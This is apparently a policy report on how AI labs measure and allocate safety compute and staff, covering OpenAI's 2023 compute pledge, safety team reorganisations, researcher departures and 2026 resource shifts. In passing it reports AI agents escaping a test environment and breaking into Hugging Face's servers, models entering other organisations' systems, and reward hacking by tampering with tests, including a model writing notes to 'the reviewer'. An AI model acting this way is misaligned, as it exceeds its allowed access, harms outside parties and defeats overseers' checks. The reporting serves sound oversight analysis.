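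Misuse classifiers are models that check customers' requests, or the main model's answers, for signs of things like weapons development. They protect the public, and a lab might run them even if they annoyed paying customers, but the compute they use grows with the number of requests. If sales double, the classifiers use about twice as many chips, and a lab that counts them as safety spending will report more safety compute even if its safety researchers have no more than before. Developing a better classifier is research, but running a finished one is closer to an ordinary operating expense.

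Tests for dangerous abilities are difficult to count as safety spending because the same result can serve both safety and capability work. Suppose a lab measures how well a model finds flaws in software. Evaluators need the score to decide whether to restrict the model, and capability researchers can use it to see whether their latest training method worked. The sales team may also put it in an advertisement. Some of the jobs involved are clearly about safety. For example, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that OpenAI was recruiting a researcher specialising in biological and chemical risks. But a lab would run some tests of software skills regardless of its views on safety.

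An imaginary lab has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 for research and development and 400 for customers. Of the 600 research and development units, 18 go to alignment and interpretability research, 12 to testing for dangerous abilities, and 60 to training models to follow instructions. Misuse classifiers use 30 of the 400 customer units.

| What the lab counts as safety | Units | Share of research and development compute | Share of all compute |
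|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 18 | 3% | 1.8% |
| The above, plus testing for dangerous abilities | 30 | 5% | 3% |
| The above, plus training in following instructions | 90 | 15% | 9% |
| The above, plus misuse classifiers | 120 | Does not apply, since classifiers use customer compute | 12% |

The lab could correctly be said to give safety 1.8 percent, as its critics might put it, or 15 percent of research compute, as its press office might. Dividing all 120 units by the 600 for research would give 20 percent, but that would be wrong because the 120 units include the classifiers, which are not part of the 600.

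The narrow definitions are more informative about how teams compete for resources. Training in following instructions and customer safeguards have commercial backers inside the company, so they are less likely to lose out when chips are scarce. A reasonable rule would be to count only what the lab does beyond what it would do for profit alone, but nobody outside the lab can observe that, and managers may not know it either. It would be more practical for labs to publish the separate items, as in the table, and let readers add them up. Any law that made labs disclose a single "safety share" would have to define the term first, or it would mostly reward labs for counting more of their spending as safety.

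### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount was a reasonable stand-in for research effort when people did nearly all the work, but that has changed within a year. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher's use had passed $600 a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI put the median researcher's daily AI use at $2,400.

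At list prices, a typical researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The biological and chemical risk job at OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios. OpenAI pays less than the list price to run its own models, so the comparison overstates what it spends on AI. Still, the AI that a typical researcher uses is now worth about as much as the researcher's salary, or more.

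The share of researchers who work on safety can therefore be a badly misleading guide to safety's share of spending. A hypothetical lab has 100 researchers, each paid $400,000 a year, and 10 of them work on safety. If each capability researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI agents per working day and each safety researcher uses $600 worth, safety gets 5.8 percent of the combined spending on salaries and agents. If those two amounts are swapped, it gets 16.8 percent. The headcount share is 10 percent in both cases.

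Differences of this size are plausible, because departments have adopted agents at very different speeds. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use among active staff rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. The research figure does not separate safety from capability teams.

It isn't obvious whether safety or capability teams gain more from agents. Capability researchers often have a test score to improve, which gives an agent a clear target and a quick way to check its work. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding its objectives may have no such score, and also has to consider whether the agent doing the research can be trusted. But evaluation includes a lot of repetitive work, such as writing thousands of test questions and sorting the answers, and agents could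 take over much of it. A small evaluation team with a large agent budget might now do work that would have needed a whole department in 2024.

Agents complicate compute figures too. When a safety researcher asks an agent to write and run an experiment, the experiment counts as research compute, but the agent is a finished model answering requests, as it would for a customer. A lab could record the compute that runs the agent under safety research or under general staff use. If it chose general staff use, its published shares for safety and capability research would both leave out a growing part of the compute those teams use.

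A lab can now give a safety team far more research capacity without hiring anyone, or let it fall far behind the capability teams while its headcount stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it grows eightfold in a quarter, so even an accurate figure for July would be a poor guide to December. To track how safety teams compare with capability teams, outsiders would need each team's staff, experimental compute and agent use for the same period, updated several times a year.

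## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team leading that research got 1 or 2 percent of the company's compute, according to people who worked on it or closely with it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. The company says it is keeping its promise, and the wording was so loose that both accounts could be correct.

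### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wanted to work out within four years how to make "superintelligent" systems follow human intent. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the team needed compute as well as staff.

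The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening summary, OpenAI wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the compute "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

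Discussion of the pledge soon left out some of these details. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the words "secured to date", but also quoted a tweet in which Leike wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount". A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". A share of all OpenAI's compute would be a much bigger promise, because it would grow with the company.

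### The refused requests for chips

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. In the same series of posts, he gave no figures but wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

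Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, gave more detail from about six unnamed people familiar with the team. They all said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

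So even with the pledge, the team had to compete for chips as usual. It still had to apply every quarter to the same executives, who also had products to launch.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the one member who had enough influence to argue for its chips. A sixth source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's support, but if the sixth is right, even he could not get the company to deliver at the height of his influence.

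The refusals also suggest that the team didn't simply lack useful experiments. It published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Still, the team may not have been able to use the full 20 percent. It had about 25 members when it closed, so 20 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2023 would have been more than 800 H100-equivalents per member.

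All of these people had reasons to be unhappy with OpenAI, and Kahn could not name them. They spoke to him even though they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike's public statement supports their claim that the team was short of compute, but not their account of how large the shortage was.

### The 1 to 2 percent figure

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. In their account of the pledge, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

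The quoted passage doesn't explain how the four people measured the 1 to 2 percent share. If they counted chips, the age of the team's chips could make its share of computing power even lower. For example, if each of the team's chips was a third as powerful as the company's average, 2 percent of the chips would provide about 0.7 percent of the computing power. Some of the four may also have been among Kahn's sources, so the two reports may draw on fewer than ten people.

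Farrow and Marantz report that the researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. They also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, at least one senior executive had given up on the pledge while it was still in force.

The pledge had already been useful to OpenAI by then. The announcement also advertised jobs for machine-learning researchers, and Leike told *The New Yorker* that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". A company gets this benefit on the day it makes a promise, but it has to pay for the chips every quarter afterwards.

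### OpenAI's account

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly set out their own view of safety. Kahn summarized them as putting much more weight on testing models already in development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. So they could have moved compute away from Leike's kind of research without believing they were neglecting safety.

OpenAI addressed the pledge a few months later, in reply to five US senators. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), the senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it would not, what percentage of its computing resources safety research was actually getting. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise.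 Kwon described it as a multi-year commitment to give AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured". He said OpenAI had always meant it for safety efforts across the company and not for one team, and Altman said the same in public. Kwon gave no figure for the compute delivered so far.

OpenAI has a point that it did not pledge the compute to the Superalignment team alone. The longer version of the pledge dedicates the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and the same paragraph mentions contributions from many teams. But the summary introduces the team and the compute in a single sentence, so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the compute was for that team.

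OpenAI's case is weaker on what kind of work counts toward the pledge. In 2023, it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. Kwon's phrase "AI safety" covers both kinds of work. Other teams could fairly share the compute, but the original wording gives little support for counting routine safety work on a current product.

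Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit mission, but press coverage of the trial doesn't appear to include any testimony about the compute pledge. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes a fight over control of the company, its for-profit structure and Altman's honesty. Altman argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

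### What the wording allowed

By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,600. By the end of 2024 that was 5.3 percent of OpenAI's capacity, and by the end of 2025 it was 1.2 percent. (The 2025 estimate is uncertain, and across its 90 percent range the share runs from 0.9 to 1.6 percent.)

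The phrase "over the next four years" allows even smaller amounts. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table applies these readings to the 2023 stock and compares the results with the bigger promise some people thought OpenAI had made.

| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents reserved | Share of capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
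|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, growing with the company | 20,600, rising to about 350,000 by the end of 2025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in every year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1,030, then 17,510 from July 2026 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

*The New Yorker* valued the pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars, which fits the second row best. Running 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.4 billion. The 5 percent version would cost about $360 million.

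OpenAI could also wait until the end and give up little computing time. The capacity it had at the end of 2025 could do as much computing in less than three weeks as 20,600 H100-equivalents do in four years. But compute that arrives in 2027 is a poor substitute for compute in 2023 if the aim is to solve the problem before superintelligent systems exist. The team had given itself four years to do that, and would have spent three of them waiting for compute.

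These calculations use the stock at the end of 2023 because the amount secured by July 2023 isn't public. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July than in December, but "secured" could include chips it had contracted for and not yet received. If OpenAI's contracts in July 2023 already covered everything it had at the end of 2024, the pledge would come to 77,200 H100-equivalents, or 4.4 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025.

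Whether OpenAI was behind schedule when it dissolved the team also depends on the reading. If capacity grew at a steady rate through 2024, it was about 170,000 H100-equivalents in mid-May. The second row would then require about 12 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent if the July 2023 stock was only half the year-end figure. A team with 1 or 2 percent was far below either, so OpenAI's growth can't explain the gap. Under the 5 percent reading, the requirement would be about 3 percent with the larger stock and 1.5 percent with the smaller one, so the team might have been receiving the required share. Under the last row, OpenAI was on schedule.

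OpenAI might also count compute that other teams used for superintelligence alignment. A critic would need to know that amount to show that the company broke even the stricter version of its promise, but neither Kahn's sources nor *The New Yorker*'s give it.

### Five missing terms

OpenAI could have prevented most of this argument by specifying five things.

| Missing term | A strict version | A loose version that the wording or OpenAI's later account allows |
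|---|---|---|
| Total | A stated number of chips or chip-hours, including future contracts | Whatever OpenAI later decides it had "secured" by July 2023 |
| Schedule | A minimum for each quarter | Most of the compute in the final year |
| Owner | A named team that decides how to use the compute | Any team, with executives deciding each quarter |
| Eligible work | Research on aligning superintelligent systems | Any safety work in the company |
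| Checking | Regular figures that an outsider can audit | The company's own assurance |

Which work counts toward the pledge may now matter most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 percent of the compute used to run them. This 20 percent is unrelated to the pledge. But if monitoring counts as safety work, OpenAI would use the full 20,600 H100-equivalents it pledged by monitoring models that run on 103,000, about 6 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. It could then meet the pledge without giving alignment researchers any more compute.

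Altman has also described the company's plans in broad terms. The business news site Tech Brew reports that he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

OpenAI promised in 2023 to share the results of the research, but it didn't promise to report how much compute the research received. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to deliver the compute as late as the end of the four years, in July 2027, nobody could yet prove a breach, even with full access to the company's records. The lack of a schedule also weakened the team inside OpenAI, because when managers met to set the next quarter's compute budget, Leike could cite the pledge but not an amount that was due.

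## What happens to safety teams in reorganisations?

When a lab closes a safety team, its members usually move to other teams at the lab. Some of the work continues, but the people doing it may no longer share a manager or a budget. News reports give names and dates for most of these changes, but they almost never include how many staff and how much compute the work had a year later.

A company can dissolve a safety team, spread its work among other teams, or keep it together under a new reporting line. Suppose a company has ten people who test whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. If it dissolves their team and gives the task to nobody else, the tests stop. If it spreads the work among other teams, the tests continue, but the ten testers now report to several managers who have other priorities. If it changes only the reporting line, the ten people keep running the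 tests, but a different executive sets their budget and is the first to hear about worrying results.

Real cases often mix these changes.

| Team | Date | Staff affected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | Dissolved, and some staff moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Dissolved, and staff moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Dissolved, and staff moved to other teams |
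| OpenAI, all safety teams | July 2026 | Unknown | New reporting line, under an executive for research and safety |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Unknown | Work divided by type of risk; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |
| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | September 2026 | About 90 | New reporting line, under global affairs |

### The teams OpenAI closed

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI a month before the dissolution, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

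An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded from the closure that OpenAI no longer seemed to take catastrophic risk seriously. The closure alone is weak evidence, because a company might well merge any team that had just lost both its leaders. The refusals of the team's requests for chips, which came before the resignations, are better evidence.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving, and CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns* (2024) reported at the same time that the team was closing. Brundage wrote that its members would move to other teams, and OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company. At least one colleague, Rosie Campbell, resigned soon after, and PC Gamer's *Shifting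 corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she gave both the team's closure and Brundage's exit as reasons. So a company can lose people in a reorganisation even if it offers them all other jobs.

The Mission Alignment team is a doubtful case, because it may not have done much safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026), and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* used the company's own description of the team's purpose, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the website Ftrain quotes another version of Ropek's opening, which describes a team that explained the company's mission to the public and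 its own staff. Platformer described the team in similar terms. If that description is right, OpenAI lost very little research or testing when it closed the team.

### One executive for research and safety

In July 2026, OpenAI made all its safety teams report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing *Wired*). Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

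A few weeks later, a dispute arose over the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks to senior staff in existing teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The day after Constantin's article came out, OpenAI told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

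The two accounts describe much the same arrangement, with a senior person in charge of each type of risk, but differ on whether it is still a team. That depends on facts neither side has published. OpenAI's description is fair if Jain has staff and a budget for comparing the risks with each other, but the *Financial Times* is closer to the truth if the three leaders are connected only on the organisation chart.

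The change may also have been smaller than it looked in the headlines, because Preparedness had been unsettled for two years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* traces its leadership. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, days before the five senators wrote to Altman. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and stepped down in 2025. OpenAI said then that preparedness work was spread across several teams and overseen by an internal Safety Advisory Group. So part of the change the *Financial Times* reported in 2026 may have happened a year earlier.

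Still, the timing was awkward, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company might reasonably reorganise after such a failure, but outsiders would expect it to say who was now in charge. OpenAI did not publicly name Jain as the person these leaders reported to until a reporter's article made it respond.

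### Google's move, and older cases elsewhere

Google moved one of its safety teams further from the people who build its models. In August 2026, it told staff that DeepMind's AI responsibility team would join global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the team at roughly 90 people and dates the change to early September. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

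*The Wall Street Journal* reported the move after seeing the internal email. According to Shopifreaks' summary of the report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main model, were doing. Some asked to transfer to research groups. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a worry that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

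Two years earlier, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from the company's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google sent other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group, so it didn't think one arrangement suited all of them. But if being close to developers helped the people who tested models in 2024, Google needs to explain why it matters less in 2026.

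The responsibility team may have moved because DeepMind as a whole was losing some of its separation from Google. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab, with Demis Hassabis leaving as chief executive and nobody succeeding him. That change had little to do with safety, and it could have moved the team even if nobody had set out to weaken it.

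Global affairs also housed an earlier group, Responsible Innovation, which acted as Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. That group lost its leader and was restructured in early 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven, but it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Both cases are too old to show how these companies staff safety now. Outsiders have even less information about xAI, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

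### Should safety teams sit with the researchers?

The best argument for putting safety staff next to researchers is that a model is easiest to fix while it is still in training. Someone watching a training run may notice on the third day that the model has begun to cheat on coding tasks, and ask for a change to the rewards. A separate team that receives the finished model a month later can report the same fault, but fixing it may mean repeating part of the run. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it wanted to detect worrying behaviour earlier in training, which is difficult without access to the runs.

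A single executive can also settle disputes quickly. If Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, she can't dismiss a safety problem as another department's business, and she can move chips between the two without asking the chief executive.

When a reorganisation puts research and safety under one head, she can settle a dispute over chips without anyone above her hearing about it. She decides according to her incentives, which usually favour capability because it is easier to measure. If the teams had separate heads, the dispute would go to someone senior to both, who would at least learn that it existed.

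Dividing the work by type of risk can also leave gaps. OpenAI's agents needed hacking skill to break into Hugging Face, but they also had to ignore the limits of a test. A cybersecurity lead might study the hacking and leave the ignored limits to alignment researchers, who might assume that the cybersecurity lead was handling them. Someone has to be responsible for how the two problems combine, and according to OpenAI that person is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

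A separate budget makes cuts to a safety team visible. If the team has 500 chips in March and 300 in June, its manager can show the board both numbers. After a reorganisation moves its members into five other teams, each of those teams reports one total for all its work, and someone has to go through the experiments one by one to find the cut.

Independence is more complicated, because a safety team can depend on the developers or on the company's public position. Google's testers no longer answer to the lab that builds Gemini, so its managers can't punish an inconvenient result by cutting the testers' budget. But the testers now work for the part of Google that argues with governments about regulation. They may find that a model gives dangerous help with a chemical weapon while their own executives are opposing a law that would make Google publish the result. They also rely on Gemini's developers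 for early access to models, which is harder to insist on from another part of the company.

Different arrangements probably suit different kinds of safety work. Alignment researchers who want to change how a model learns need to work closely with the teams that train it. The people who decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release should not get their budget from anyone whose bonus depends on releasing it. A lab could have both arrangements, though some work would be duplicated. OpenAI has placed both kinds of work under Glaese, and Google has moved some of its testers away from the models they test. This judgement is based on incentives, because no public study compares how often labs with different structures catch serious problems.

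### Who left, and why

The best-known figure on departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained. The others had left within months, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated but were "people sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

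Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was relying partly on what former colleagues told him. His count covers people who worked on long-term risks and leaves out the larger number who worked on the safety of existing products. It also includes only those who remained from the original group, so if OpenAI had hired ten people for the same work over the summer, the group would have had 26 members in August. He could not speak for everyone's motives, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and not ready for it.

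More senior people left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Heidecke; Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Axios doesn't say why they left, so their exits aren't evidence of a fight over resources.

David Robinson explained why he left OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years there and says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. He complained mostly about a lack of time and expertise. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", and that he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear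 reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to copy those industries' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

This resembles Rasmussen's description of drift. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the pace of launches for the lack of care. A team under that pressure can have less time for each model even as its headcount grows. This is one person's account, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak out. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and real-time monitoring.

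Leike's resignation remains the clearest case of someone senior leaving partly over compute. Other people left for reasons that had little to do with chips or staff. Brundage thought he could "be more effective externally". *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a researcher's campaign against Google's sales to US immigration agencies and its possible military contracts.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach for the company. He said talking to METR was his job.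 Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Without seeing what the three researchers shared, an outsider can't tell who is right. Either way, this was a dispute about confidentiality and should be counted separately from resignations over resources. It could still weaken safety work. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). If evaluators hesitate before sending material to an outside tester, the tester will learn less, even if OpenAI keeps the same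 number of evaluators.

### Did OpenAI replace them?

OpenAI has usually filled the top safety jobs, but the people in them often haven't stayed long. Schulman took over alignment work from Leike and left for Anthropic about three months later, in August 2024. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left that November. Her successor, Heidecke, stayed in the job about two years. Jain took over when he left, and OpenAI called her its interim head of safety systems in July and its "head of safety" in August. Preparedness had two heads in its first year. When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, their leaders' jobs ended too.

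Changes below that level are much harder to trace. A lab can replace an experienced researcher with a new graduate and report no change in headcount. If 14 members of a 30-person team leave and the lab hires 14 more, the team is back at full size, but nearly half its members don't remember why it rejected a particular test two years earlier. A reorganisation makes this worse if it also separates the people who do remember.

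Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he continued to work on alignment. OpenAI lost his knowledge of its models, but the field kept a researcher, possibly with better access to compute. Counting resignations at OpenAI therefore overstates the damage to safety research as a whole, but not the damage to OpenAI, which still has to make its own models safe.

### How to tell whether a reorganisation weakened a team

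Headcount is the simplest thing to check, as long as it includes everyone who does the work, whichever team they are on. For Google, that means comparing the number of people who test Gemini for chemical and biological risks in September 2027 with the number in September 2026. If many of the 90 transfer to research groups, the function has shrunk even though the team still exists, unless they continue the same tests or other people replace them.

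A similar comparison is needed for compute, but no lab appears to have published one. It would show how much compute the affected projects used in the quarter before the reorganisation and in each of the four quarters after it, both in chip-hours and as a share of research compute. One quarter of data after the reorganisation is too little, because an executive who has just promised that nothing will change has a strong incentive to protect the budget for a few months. OpenAI could settle much of the argument over Preparedness by publishing these figures for its three areas of risk.

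The power to delay a release is easier to observe, because labs sometimes use it. After both of its July reorganisations, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Somebody was still testing models against that framework and the company acted on the result, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had stopped doing preparedness work. But the delay doesn't show whether Jain could have stopped the launch over Altman's objection or could only advise him. The preparedness function is weaker if each delay depends on his agreement.

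The last thing to check is whether safety staff can reach the board without going through the managers they might need to complain about. If a warning had to pass through three managers, and each passed on 80 percent of what they heard, only about half of all warnings would reach the top. The safety and security committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 could offer a shorter route. Wang, Korbak and Balesni addressed their letter to it, but only after they had lost their jobs. A route to the board is also less useful if its members are unlikely to challenge the chief executive, and Tech Brew, summarising *The New Yorker*'s investigation, describes OpenAI's board as filled with Altman's allies. Stronger evidence of an independent route would be a rule that lets the head of safety meet the committee without Glaese, Chen or Altman present, and minutes showing that these meetings happen.

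## When have labs moved resources toward safety and security?

Frontier labs moved staff and time toward safety and security several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers and stopped work on most new product features. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that it had paused some training after its models got into other organisations' computer systems. On November 30, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies, which have given figures for staff and delays, but neither appears to have published how much compute it moved.

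### Anthropic's reallocation in April

The first of these moves began in early April, about four months before Anthropic disclosed any incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a company-wide effort, started by the security team, to harden the company's defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls weren't built for. Engineers were adding infrastructure faster than a security operation of fixed size could keep up with.

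Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers rotated into safeguards and security from pretraining, the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

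Exit criteria are a better safeguard than a fixed end date, since a team can't return to its earlier work just because a month has passed. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged whether each team had met them, and it did not list them in its post, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

Moving engineers to security temporarily can still leave lasting improvements. Anthropic reports that it cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Those changes stay in place after the engineers leave, though somebody has to maintain them. Monitoring, however, needs people to answer alerts every day.

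The move was small relative to the company. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of about $1.2 million per employee per year, 150 engineers for three months would have cost about $45 million, or 1.4 percent of the personnel bill for the first half of 2026. This estimate excludes the researchers and whatever Anthropic lost by delaying product features, which was probably the larger cost.

Counting all 150 as safety staff would also be too generous, because customers pay for reliability and privacy, and Anthropic hasn't published how many engineers went to each area. A company that cared only about its own property would also protect its model weights. The April effort therefore fits the prediction that security against theft competes better for budget than work on preventing public catastrophes.

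### A month without new training environments

In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for reinforcement learning. An environment is a task and a way of scoring it, such as a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. If the model can get a high score by tampering with the tests, training rewards it for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. One sign was that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one.

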